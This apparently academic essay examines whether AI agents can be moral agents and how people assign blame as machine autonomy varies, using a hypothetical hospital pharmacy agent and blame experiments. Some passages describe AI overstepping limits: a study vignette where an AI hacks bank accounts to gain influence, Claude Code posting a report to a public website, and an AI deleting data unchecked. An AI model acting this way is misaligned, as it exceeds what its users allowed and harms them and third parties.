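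The trainee's case is easier to judge than Frankfurt's because her supervisor can only prevent an order, whereas Frankfurt's neuroscientist can force the murder. The trainee could have chosen the right batch at any time, so even people who reject Frankfurt's argument can agree that she is responsible.

Fischer and Ravizza's test gives the same result, because it considers only the mechanism that actually produced the act. An unused veto isn't normally part of that mechanism. If the trainee became careless because she expected her supervisor to catch her mistakes, the veto would affect the mechanism, but the carelessness would still be her own. A machine that had the trainee's understanding could therefore be a moral agent at setting 2, so moving it to setting 3 would not be what made it one.

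#### Approval beforehand

Now suppose the trainee can only propose orders, and none takes effect until her supervisor signs it. The supervisor is now actively using her control. But many people need approval for what they do at work and can still do wrong. A police officer who lies in an application for a search warrant does wrong when she submits it, even if the judge rejects it.

The need for approval changes the trainee's act from issuing an order to proposing one. She is fully responsible for a careless proposal, whether or not her supervisor signs it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, her deliberation produces the proposal, and the order results from both her deliberation and her supervisor's.

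How much the trainee and the supervisor each contribute to the order depends on how carefully the supervisor reads the proposals. The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, whose account Gudmunsen develops, define the "causal source" of an action as the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. If the supervisor signs everything, whether the hospital buys a drug depends almost entirely on what the trainee proposes. If she studies every proposal and rejects many, her decisions matter much more. Occasionally two causes are equally strong, and Deery and Nahmias allow that people may then share responsibility.

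Two hospitals can therefore have the same approval rule and still divide control very differently. But the trainee is a moral agent in both, and a machine with her understanding would be a moral agent under setting 1.

#### Values altered between acts

A more troubling kind of control changes what a person wants. In an example by Alfred Mele, which Gudmunsen retells, Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work, while her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life. Their dean can't persuade Beth to change, so he has scientists secretly alter her values to match Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new devotion to work, but she endorses it completely.

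Beth now responds to reasons exactly as Ann does, but Mele thinks that Beth's autonomy has been violated, and many people agree that she isn't responsible for how she now lives. If they are right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history. By Fischer and Ravizza's test, Beth isn't responsible because the mechanism behind her acts, though it responds to reasons, isn't her own.

Frankfurt disagrees, arguing that a person who identifies with what moves her to act is responsible for what she does, however she came to be that way. Beth identifies with her new values, so she is responsible. An advantage of this view is that we don't need to investigate people's pasts before blaming them. But it also lets the scientists make Beth fully responsible for a life she had rejected a week earlier, as long as they change her enough that she approves of it.

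People constantly influence one another's values in more ordinary ways. A supervisor might show the trainee a report on patients whose treatment was late, knowing it will make her more careful. Wheeler, drawing on Dennett, notes that one can sometimes control an agent without undermining its autonomy, by controlling outside factors its own mechanisms respond to. The supervisor's report changes the trainee through her own reasoning, whereas the scientists bypass Beth's reasoning.

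Retraining the pharmacy agent to give more weight to cost and less to delay resembles what the scientists do to Beth. Unlike Beth, however, the software had no values to override, only a target that other people chose. The comparison would matter more for a machine that had come to hold values through its own reflection. If its developers suddenly rewrote those values, Fischer and Ravizza's test would give us a reason not to hold it responsible for what it did immediately afterward.

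Developers who can rewrite a machine's values but haven't done so are like Frankfurt's neuroscientist, who could intervene but doesn't, and the machine could still be responsible for its acts. Changing the machine from setting 1 to setting 3 doesn't rewrite its values. If a developer increases a machine's latitude and retrains it on the same day, only the retraining affects whether its values are its own.

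#### Design from the start

The last kind of control is over what an agent is like to begin with. In a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, Johnson objects that computer systems will always be the products of human behaviour and decisions, however independent they become. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä make a similar objection, discussed by Gudmunsen, that even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent wouldn't be responsible, because other agents engineered its character, much as the scientists engineered Beth's.

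The usual reply is that people didn't choose their genes or upbringing either. Gudmunsen lists Himma and Powers among the philosophers who discuss this reply. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that an agent can be autonomous even in a fully determined world, as long as its choices come from goals and values that are authentically its own. But this doesn't explain why a designed agent's goals can't be authentic if a person's can be, despite her upbringing.

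Philosophers have examined this question using imaginary humans. In another of Mele's examples, a being called Diana assembles a zygote in a woman named Mary. The universe is deterministic, and Diana knows its laws and its entire state. She arranges the zygote's atoms so that the child, Ernie, will grow into a rational, self-controlled man who does a particular thing thirty years later. In a modified version, she plans everything Ernie will ever do.

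Derk Pereboom imagines less powerful designers, neuroscientists who program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly. As a result, Plum eventually decides to kill someone called White. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible, whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the murder. He uses such cases to argue that nobody would be responsible for anything if determinism were true.

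Fischer treats Plum differently from Beth because the scientists overrode Beth's existing values, whereas Plum had none before he was programmed. The programming gave Plum the only mechanism he has ever had, so Fischer thinks it can be Plum's own. On this reading, an artificial agent could pass the test despite being designed, as long as it responded to reasons, including moral ones.

Gudmunsen thinks this treats design too leniently, and proposes that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it. In the modified example, Diana's design is the source of everything Ernie does. Parents choose to have a child, but their choice doesn't reliably lead to any particular act thirty years later, so ordinary children can be autonomous. Gudmunsen concludes that no existing artificial system is autonomous in this sense. A designer might avoid the problem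 by leaving an agent's character to chance or evolution. Gudmunsen prefers evolution, doubting that randomly chosen desires would produce a coherent agent.

One of Mele's cases poses a difficulty for this proposal. In it, Beth's values are changed by an electrical field she passes through, not by the scientists. Gudmunsen accepts that Beth could then be responsible, since no other agent changed her. Fischer raises a similar difficulty about Ernie. Suppose Diana assembles the same zygote by accident, with no idea of what it will lead to. Gudmunsen's rule still counts her action as the source of what Ernie does, but if lightning had assembled the same zygote, Ernie could be responsible. It is hard to see why Diana's accident should excuse him when a lightning strike would not.

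It is also unclear whether design causes everything an artificial agent does. Gudmunsen argues that an agent's individual acts can be traced back to its designers because they limit what it can do, for example by giving it no way to fly. But a limit on someone's options usually isn't the strongest cause of which option she chooses. When Claude Code failed to upload a report and tried a public website instead, the user's request and the failed upload may have had more to do with that choice than any particular decision by its developers. The designers' choices are a much better explanation for the behavior of software with a narrow task, such as the pharmacy agent.

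Semler asks whether we should change our minds about the moral agency of TJ, the English-speaking extraterrestrial, if we learned that TJ came from biological procreation, a laboratory or a powerful magician. If TJ could recognise a wrong, explain it and decide not to commit it, I expect most people would find TJ's origin less important than these abilities. A laboratory that planned all of TJ's crimes would certainly be responsible for them, but TJ might be responsible as well.

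Whether being designed rules out moral agency is disputed, but changing an agent's autonomy setting doesn't change its origin. If being designed does rule out moral agency, the hospital can't make the system a moral agent by removing the pharmacist's oversight.

### An agent that hands a decision back

So far, someone else has decided how much latitude the agent has, but an agent can also limit its own. Under setting 3, for example, the pharmacy agent refers an order to the pharmacist when it meets an unusual rise in demand. In a person, this can show good judgement, as when a tired pharmacist asks a colleague to check her calculation because she recognises a reason not to rely on herself.

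Wheeler uses the term "meta-autonomy" for cases where an agent deliberately gives up control to get a result it wants. His example is tennis players who spin a racquet to decide who serves first. They choose to let chance decide, and they know why. The term could also apply to a pharmacist who hands over a decision about an order, since she chooses to give up control of it.

The pharmacy agent may just apply the threshold from the rule for acting or asking. That doesn't rule out its responding to reasons, because a pharmacist could use the same threshold. She might calculate that she should ask about any order she is less than 98% sure of, and consistently follow that rule. Her calculation would be one way of responding to reasons, provided she could also see when the threshold was wrong.

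We can apply Fischer and Ravizza's test by keeping the mechanism the same, changing the situation, and seeing whether the agent's decisions about handing over control change in a pattern that makes sense.

| What changes | A conscientious pharmacist | Software with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast becomes less certain | Asks a colleague | Asks a colleague |
| A mistake would now be fatal | Asks even if she is fairly sure | Asks no more often than before |
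| The colleague on duty has made three errors that night | Finds someone else to ask | Asks the same colleague |
| Her brother is a patient on one of two wards that need the last boxes | Hands over the decision because she has a conflict of interest | Has no comparable reason to hand it over |
| Nobody can answer for six hours, and a patient needs the drug in two | Decides, and explains herself later | Waits for an answer |

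The software gets the first row right but resembles the man who recognises only one price as too high, because it responds to uncertainty without grasping why it matters. Engineers could add the severity of mistakes, the colleague's record and a time limit to its calculation. Its decisions would then follow a more sensible pattern, but only because the engineers had recognised these reasons. The software would still fail when a reason came up that nobody had anticipated.

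An agent built on a language model might do better, because it could read in a message that the colleague on duty was unwell and decide to ask someone else, even though no engineer had listed illness as a factor. Such an agent isn't following a simple threshold, so the contrast between following a threshold and responding to reasons becomes less useful. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a different contrast that sceptics draw, between acting for reasons and merely acting in accordance with them. For example, a trainee who copies everything her colleague does will ask for help at the right times, but not because she sees why she should.

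We can test the trainee by giving her a case that her colleague has never faced. We can test the language model by removing the reason it gave and leaving everything else the same. Suppose it says that it is asking someone else because the colleague is ill. If it still avoids the colleague after we delete the message about the illness, the stated reason didn't produce its decision. Passing many such tests would be good evidence of receptivity, but the tests would have to include moral reasons, and Semler argues that existing AI systems are not responsive to those.

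Some philosophers would not accept even a perfect record. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models only map inputs to probable outputs, which are neither guided by reasons nor "owned as commitments". These models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same agent might hand back an order on one run and place it on the next. Keshet denies that this variation amounts to choice. He seems right about that, because the tennis players chose to use chance for a purpose, whereas other people usually set the randomness in a language model.

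His claim about input and output is less convincing by itself, because a complete description of a pharmacist's brain might not mention reasons either, but she would still have them. The point about commitment is stronger. If a pharmacist tells her colleagues that she will always ask about antidotes, they can hold her to it, and she has a reason to keep doing it later. Software can produce the same sentence without its later behaviour depending on it. Developers could store the sentence and make the software follow it, but the software would then be following a rule they had chosen to enforce.

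*The Specification Trap* (2025) uses Fischer and Ravizza's account to make a related objection. It imagines a system that appears responsive to reasons but only optimises a "frozen" reward signal, a measure of success that doesn't change. The paper holds that such a system fits the description of responsiveness but lacks the process that makes responsiveness genuine. However, it also proposes to judge AI systems by their functional organisation, so a critic needs to say what is missing from a system that is organised in the right way and responds to the right reasons. The most plausible answer is that the system can't question the measure it optimises. The pharmacy agent, unlike a pharmacist, can't ask whether its hospital gives too little weight to late treatment.

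This difference also determines how to judge an agent that takes more latitude than it has. Suppose a trainee places an urgent order without waiting for her supervisor's hour to pass. She may have acted well if she realised that the patient couldn't wait, or badly if she was only impatient. Her colleagues can ask which it was and praise or blame her accordingly. If the pharmacy agent does the same thing because a variable crossed a threshold, the hospital can ask whether the threshold was a good one, but it should ask the people who chose it.

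An agent deserves credit for knowing when to hand a decision back only if it could also hand one back for the wrong reasons. A pharmacist who refers every difficult case to someone else may be avoiding blame, and her colleagues could fairly call her a coward. Software that does the same is only badly adjusted, so it wouldn't deserve credit for referring the right cases.

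## How people assign blame as machine autonomy varies

People who work with software, such as nurses on a ward, may blame it for the decisions it hands back even if it deserves neither credit nor blame for them. Psychologists have tested whether a machine's autonomy changes how people divide blame between humans and machines. In the most direct test, people blamed an AI system more, and its user less, when the system itself had chosen to do something harmful. Giving the system even more autonomy made no further difference.

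### Who chose the harmful act

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with people in the UK and US. The participants read a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown. In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions:

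- **Low autonomy:** Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank.
- **Medium autonomy:** Brown tells the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the accounts.
- **High autonomy:** Brown only mentions that he wants to raise funds for a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence, and decides to hack the accounts.

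The low-autonomy version is a case of misuse. The other two are cases of misalignment, in which an AI system does something its user didn't want. The three versions roughly match Falcone and Castelfranchi's executive, planning and goal autonomy.

Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one of them more didn't require blaming the other less. The table gives the average ratings.

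| Version | AI as cause | Blame of AI | Brown as cause | Blame of Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| Medium autonomy | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
| High autonomy | 78 | 73 | 48 | 49 |

From the low to the medium version, blame of the AI rose by 27 points and blame of Brown fell by 37. In standard deviations, a measure called d, these changes were 0.86 for the AI and 1.36 for Brown. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. From the medium to the high version, no average in the table changed by more than 3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

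However, the low and medium versions differ in Brown's intent as well as the AI's autonomy. In the low version he is a "malicious user" who orders a theft, while in the medium version his request is innocent. People would probably blame him less for the innocent request whatever they thought of the AI. Carro and Lagnado themselves suggest that people put most of the blame on whoever intended the harmful act.

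The experiment also didn't vary whether a person had to approve the AI's actions. The pharmacy agent chooses the batch under all three settings, so in this respect it always resembles the AI in the medium version. We can't tell from these results whether nurses would blame the agent less under setting 1, where a pharmacist has to place the order.

### The same act by a human and by a machine

In their third experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles for another 160 people, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the accounts. The table shows how much people blamed the hacker in each case.

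| Who hacked the accounts | Told to hack them | Told only to make money |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47 | 74 |
| Human | 87 | 94 |

People blamed a human who obeyed an order to hack almost as much as one who came up with the idea himself. They blamed an AI much less if it had only obeyed. Carro and Lagnado favour the explanation that people think a human can refuse an order and an AI can't. An AI's autonomy would then affect blame more than a human's, because people assume a human always has some.

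The comparison has weaknesses. The figures for the AI and the human come from different experiments with separate groups of participants. The reversed story is also strange, since the AI wants the money for its own political campaign.

### Humans and AI systems on the same team

The experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake if their teammate is an AI system than if it is another human. This seems at first to conflict with the results above.

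Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that assessed loan applications at a bank. An audit found the team responsible for a mistake, such as basing customers' borrowing limits on their backgrounds, but did not establish which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility by moving a slider between the two members, so giving one member more meant giving the other less.

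In the first study, 302 people imagined themselves on the team. On average they took 48% of the responsibility when their teammate was an AI system and 41% when it was a colleague, a small difference (d = 0.24). In the second study, 602 people judged someone else, called Employee 1. They gave Employee 1 about 12 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system (d = 0.71 for a serious mistake and 0.60 for a minor one). The other two studies found differences of 9 to 10 points.

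These are comparisons between teams, so they don't show that people always blame a human more than an AI. In the first study, participants with an AI teammate still gave it slightly more than half the responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues propose that perceived autonomy explains the effect. In the second study, participants also judged which team member had more freedom to make decisions. They saw a bigger gap in freedom between Employee 1 and an AI system than between Employee 1 and a colleague. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points.

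This evidence is weaker than an experiment that varied the AI's autonomy would provide. Participants judged the team members' freedom after assigning responsibility, so some may have described Employee 1 as freer to justify having blamed him. More than half of the effect also remained unexplained. The studies were not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their hypotheses and analysis beforehand.

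The fourth study tested another explanation, that people hold AI systems less responsible because they see less of a mind in them. Participants did rate the AI lower than a human teammate on abilities such as telling right from wrong, but these ratings didn't explain how they divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that when people assign blame, they care less about an AI's mental abilities than about how much freedom its role gives it to choose. But they measured perceived freedom and perceived mind in different studies, so they didn't compare the two explanations directly.

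The slider also measures only how blame is divided, so a human's share can rise just because the other party is blamed less. Suppose someone thinks two human colleagues each deserve 60 points of blame on separate scales. On the slider, each gets half. If an AI system replaces one of them and she thinks it deserves only 30 points, the remaining human's share rises to 60/90, or 67%, even though she blames that person just as much as before. The experiments can't distinguish this from a real increase in blame of the human, so they don't establish that working with an AI makes people feel more responsible.

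The slider results are compatible with those of Carro and Lagnado, because in both cases people put less of the blame on a machine when they think it had less freedom to choose. In the bank team, nobody knows who made the mistake, and people seem to assume that the AI was following instructions. In the medium version of the hacking story, participants read that the AI had decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts.

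### The developer, the user and the victim

In their fourth experiment, which had a final sample of 159 people, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In the low-autonomy version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could help attack banks, but released it to beat competitors. In the medium version, the developer hadn't tested it properly.

| Version | Blame of AI | Blame of user | Blame of developer |
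|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| Medium autonomy | 68 | 36 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, with no significant difference between them. The AI's autonomy may still affect how much people blame its developer, because the developer's behaviour also changed, from ignoring a known danger to failing to look for one, and the effects of the two changes could have cancelled out. The experiment also had no version with a careful developer, so it can't show whether people blame developers just for making a machine that acts alone.

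Adding the developer lowered blame of the user in the medium version from 50 in the second experiment to 36, even though the new story mentioned that Brown had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Blame of the AI didn't change significantly. The average ratings of everyone involved added up to about 123 without the developer and 187 with it, so people evidently don't divide a fixed amount of blame. But they may still blame one human less when the story includes another they can blame.

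The fifth experiment added a candidate for blame within the machine by dividing the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the medium version, blame of the user fell to 28, compared with 50 when the story described the AI as a single system, even though the user made the same request and software chose and carried out the theft in both cases.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide blame when they can no longer blame the machine. They asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases where an AI system had helped cause harm. Each participant divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the deployer (the company that ran the AI). About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The participants then learned that an AI can't be legally at fault, and divided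 the 100% again without it.

Three participants first divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's share in different ways.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant shifted all of the AI's share of the blame to the deployer. The second kept the blame among the other three parties in the same proportions as before. The third blamed the deployer less than before and the victim much more, although neither had done anything new.

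In 73% of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, part of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim. Some of this is arithmetic, because everyone else's percentage rises even when people keep the same proportions between them. A stricter measure that allows for this gave 27%. Some people might also have changed their answers just because they were asked twice, and the experiment had no comparison group to check this.

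Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the AI's autonomy, but some participants mentioned it. One gave an AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first". Another also blamed the AI for the deletion, but noted that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed. People in a hospital could easily have the same two opinions about a wrong order under setting 3.

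### When a person has less to decide

Giving software more decisions often leaves fewer for the person who supervises it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the supervisor's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had a few seconds in each one to choose from up to six actions, such as changing the drone's route. Depending on the group, a second AI system left all six available or ruled out all but four, two or one as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

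People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash, and felt they had done less to cause it, than people with two, four or six. Having two actions and having six did not differ significantly. A supervisor can apparently lose most of her options without feeling less responsible, as long as she still has a real choice.

Everyone could also reject all the available actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection wasn't a meaningful choice, because it couldn't resolve the emergency. The same might be true of the pharmacist's veto under setting 2. If cancelling an order would leave a ward without the drug, and she can't order a different batch, she may not feel that the decision is hers.

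The restriction had no significant effect on how responsible people thought the developer was. Its effect on their ratings of the AI is less clear. Faas and colleagues describe these ratings as unchanged, but their own analysis showed a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

### Earlier experiments

Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame*, examined how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect people's attributions. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan later studied blame at North Carolina State University. According to the university, their participants usually blamed the robot when they were told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it.

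Carro and Lagnado's experiment supports this result, but suggests that blame stops rising once the machine chooses how to reach its goal. Both experiments varied the human's role as well as the machine's. Someone who only monitors a robot has done less to cause an accident than someone who operates it, so people might blame her less even if they ignored the robot's autonomy.

Studies of cars are harder to reconcile. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made a mistake, people blamed the automated system less. But Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Nguyen and colleagues, who describe both studies, think the direction of the difference depends on which human the automated driver is compared with. Someone might blame an automated driver less than the human sharing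 the car, who should have been watching, but more than a human driving alone who had the same accident.

In both these settings, the human and the machine may have quite different duties. Meier, Wylie and Laham note in *Who's to Blame* that researchers know little about how people assign blame when a human and a machine act independently of each other. They ran three studies of such cases, with 628 participants.

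People may also have different moral expectations of machines than of humans. Carro and Lagnado describe a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person for the good of many. In the hacking stories, however, people blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. How much people blame a machine therefore depends partly on what they think it should have done, and that can vary even when its autonomy doesn't.

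### What the ratings measure

Nyilasy and colleagues combined several senses of "responsible" in one score from the second study onwards. In that study, they averaged answers about whom the outcome depended on, who was most responsible and who should take most of the punishment. A participant could have rated the AI high on the first question and low on the last, and the average would not show the difference.

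Carro and Lagnado asked about cause and blame separately. In the low-autonomy version, participants rated the AI about 15 points higher as a cause than for blame, while in the medium-autonomy version the gap was only about 6 points. People seem to have seen the obedient AI partly as a tool, which can cause harm without deserving blame. But people also say they blame the weather, so even a separate question about blame may not show whether they hold the AI morally responsible.

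In most of these experiments, people read a story and imagine how they would judge it. They may react differently to a real machine. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie wrongly told people they had failed to win a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. Afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame.

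That is much higher than the 36% of mock jurors who blamed an AI, but the figures aren't comparable. The jurors had been trained to assess legal fault and could divide it between several parties. Robovie also looked somewhat human and talked to the people it had cheated. The pharmacy agent does neither, so nurses might react to it more as the jurors did.

Another problem is that a story about an autonomous machine often makes the machine sound more competent too. An AI that receives a vague request and works out how to rob a bank seems cleverer than one that receives the plan from its user. People may blame it more because they think it could have foreseen the harm, and they rated its foresight at 69, compared with 52 for the AI that was given the plan. The story may change the AI's apparent capacity as well as its latitude, in the terms used for the pharmacy agent.

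Autonomy might also make a machine seem to have more of a mind. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) tested a related idea, that people blame AI systems because they think the systems can have guilty states of mind, such as knowingly taking a risk. In that study, the risk was that an AI system's use of a new fertiliser would poison people. The evidence for such explanations is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more. But Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much fault people assigned to an AI and how much they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel.

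Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by measuring how a description of a system's autonomy changes people's other beliefs about it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) used an imaginary assistant called Corion and separately measured how much autonomy, mind and sentience people saw in it.

A cleaner test of blame could use the hospital example. Every participant could read that the same software had chosen the same wrong batch, with only its setting varied. They could then rate the software, the pharmacist, the managers and the supplier separately for cause, wrongdoing and blame. If participants still blamed the software more at setting 3 than at setting 1, a difference in its competence couldn't be the reason.

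### Attributed blame and deserved blame

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only whom people blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. One mock juror raised the victim's fault from 10% to 25% after the AI was removed from the list, although the victim's conduct was the same and the removal was no evidence against him. People also blamed Brown less when the story described the AI in two parts, though his request hadn't changed. These shifts are a reason not to rely on people's ratings to judge what anyone deserves.

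It is also hard to call the ratings mistaken without taking a position on moral agency. Nyilasy and colleagues think participants should have divided responsibility equally, because the story gave them no reason to suspect either team member. But on the standard view, an AI system can't be morally responsible. If the choice is only between a human and an AI, a defender of that view might say that people who gave the human 65% of the responsibility gave her too little. Or the defender might refuse to use the slider, because the human may have done nothing wrong and participants couldn't use it to assign responsibility to the managers.

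Defenders of the standard view can therefore accept all these findings and still deny that any of the machines is a moral agent. But an average blame rating of 74 out of 100 makes it harder for them to claim that blaming software is obviously silly. They could reply that the participants were using "blame" loosely, which psychologists could test.

Functionalists can't settle much by counting opinions either, because Floridi and Sanders's criteria concern what a system does at a chosen level of abstraction. But the choice of level can affect how people assign blame. In the fifth hacking experiment, people blamed the user very differently depending on whether the AI was described as one system or as two components, although both descriptions were accurate. This supports the earlier worry that a company could influence who gets blamed by choosing how to describe its product. The high blame ratings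 also suggest that many people don't separate accountability from blame as Floridi and Sanders do.

The findings matter most to the normative approach, which asks how people should treat machines and so needs to know how people behave when dealing with them. In Strawson's terms, people seem willing to direct something like a reactive attitude at a machine, though a rating on a scale can't show whether they resent it. The approach still has to judge whether this is a good practice. These experiments suggest that if a hospital's incident report named the pharmacy agent as one of the parties at fault, staff might blame the agent without excusing its developer. But they might blame its user less, and if the hospital later removed the agent from the list, some of them might shift its share of the blame to the patient.

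## Who answers for what an artificial agent does

Nurses who blame the pharmacy agent for a late treatment may be blaming something that can't deserve it, but it can also be hard to find a person who does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that for some harms there is no such person. A responsibility gap, as Matthias uses the term, occurs when a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over the machine to be responsible for the harm.

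### The argument for a gap

Matthias began with how people normally assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its maker specified, the operator answers for the results, and if it has a flaw, the maker does. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle can't blame the manufacturer, but he can if the candle explodes. Sometimes neither is at fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, where a sandstorm blocks the view and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

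His argument about learning machines has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. When a machine keeps learning during use, its makers and operators can't predict or control everything it does.
3. So they aren't responsible for what they couldn't predict or control.
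4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias mostly defends the claim that makers and operators lose control. Lifts in a tall office block, for example, have to learn while they run because the traffic keeps changing. Idle lifts should wait on floor 34 during a week-long conference there, but not afterwards. The software learns by trial and error, so it will make mistakes however good its programmers are. If an executive is stranded for half an hour and misses a meeting because of one of those mistakes, the manufacturer couldn't have predicted that mistake.

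Programmers also lose the ability to check their work. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and fix any error in it, but someone who trains a neural network can only test how it behaves, because its knowledge is spread over many numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Software agents may also act where their makers can't see them, so a fault may go unnoticed for a long time.

The pharmacy agent can fit this description under setting 3. If it learns from an unusual month to reorder an antibiotic too late, nobody at the supplier or the hospital knows about the new rule, and no pharmacist sees the order.

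Matthias says little about the fourth step, that the machine isn't responsible, but the argument depends on it. Johansson and Tollon, who think some machines could be responsible, might reject it for those machines. Neither gives any reason to reject it for the pharmacy agent.

### Errors that people can expect

The managers could foresee that the agent would sometimes be wrong, even though nobody could have foreseen that it would order this antibiotic late. If three of its 400 orders each month are wrong, they can expect about 36 wrong orders a year. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine won't err on a given occasion. That is true, but people are often responsible for taking a risk even when they can't predict its outcome. A bus company that knows its brakes fail on one trip in a thousand can't excuse a crash by saying that it didn't know which trip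 it would be.

Matthias partly accepts this. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. The hospital's managers similarly fully controlled the decision to use setting 3, whatever the software did afterwards.

Suppose they decided well, after finding that pharmacists working alone made 60 wrong orders a year and testing the software carefully. The 36 remaining errors then seem more like the loss of the Mars vehicle than like the bus crash, and one could simply call them accidents. People may be reluctant to do so because a pharmacist used to choose the batch. When she chose wrongly, her colleagues could ask whether she had been careless, and even if she hadn't, she could explain herself and apologise to the patient. So the gap is smaller than Matthias supposed, but something is still missing when nobody can explain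 the choice or apologise for it.

### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

One reply to Matthias is that people can share responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that responsibility for a failure is harder to assign when the system is more complex. Perhaps the supplier never tested the software on an unusual month, the managers never asked whether it had been tested on one, and a clerk ignored a half-empty shelf. None of them caused the late treatment alone, and an investigator looking for a single culprit might excuse all three. Sharing responsibility works well here because each of them did something wrong, but there is no blame to share if everyone took reasonable care.

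Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility voluntarily. A chief pharmacist might agree to answer for all the software's orders in return for authority over it and higher pay. Patients would then know whom to ask, and the agreement could oblige her to explain, apologise and put things right. But it couldn't make her blameworthy for an order she had no way to prevent.

A hospital could also abuse such agreements, for instance by making its most junior pharmacist sign one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) warn in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that legal responsibility may be unfair and hard to enforce in court when the people held responsible lack the relevant kind of control.

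### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would rather prevent gaps in responsibility by designing machines, and the institutions around them, so that the gaps don't open. They start from a principle in the debate about autonomous weapons, that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and try to explain what such control is. Being "in the loop" isn't enough, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to direct the process.

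Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions for meaningful human control by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's test, which requires the mechanism behind a person's act to respond to reasons and be her own. Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of processes inside one person, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act.

The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, in a range of possible circumstances as well as the actual ones. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was always right, but only because it looked for snow, which was in the background of most wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

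The pharmacy agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it learns to reorder antibiotics when a ward runs low on disposable gloves, because busy wards use up both. Its orders are right for a year. Then the hospital starts buying gloves in bulk, so they no longer run low, the agent stops reordering antibiotics, and the ward runs out. The agent had responded to the supply of gloves rather than to the patients' needs, which were the hospital's reason for buying antibiotics.

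A system can meet the tracking condition without recognising any moral reason itself. If the software's orders changed reliably with the patients' needs, it would track the pharmacists' reasons even without understanding why those needs mattered. The condition therefore helps to show whether people are responsible for what the software does, but meeting it doesn't make the software a moral agent.

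The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that people may rightly react to her, for example by blaming her, because of those effects. She needn't be at the controls when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

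Responsibility can also trace back to other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do. The designers have a duty to make that check possible, and if they fail, responsibility for an accident may trace back to them.

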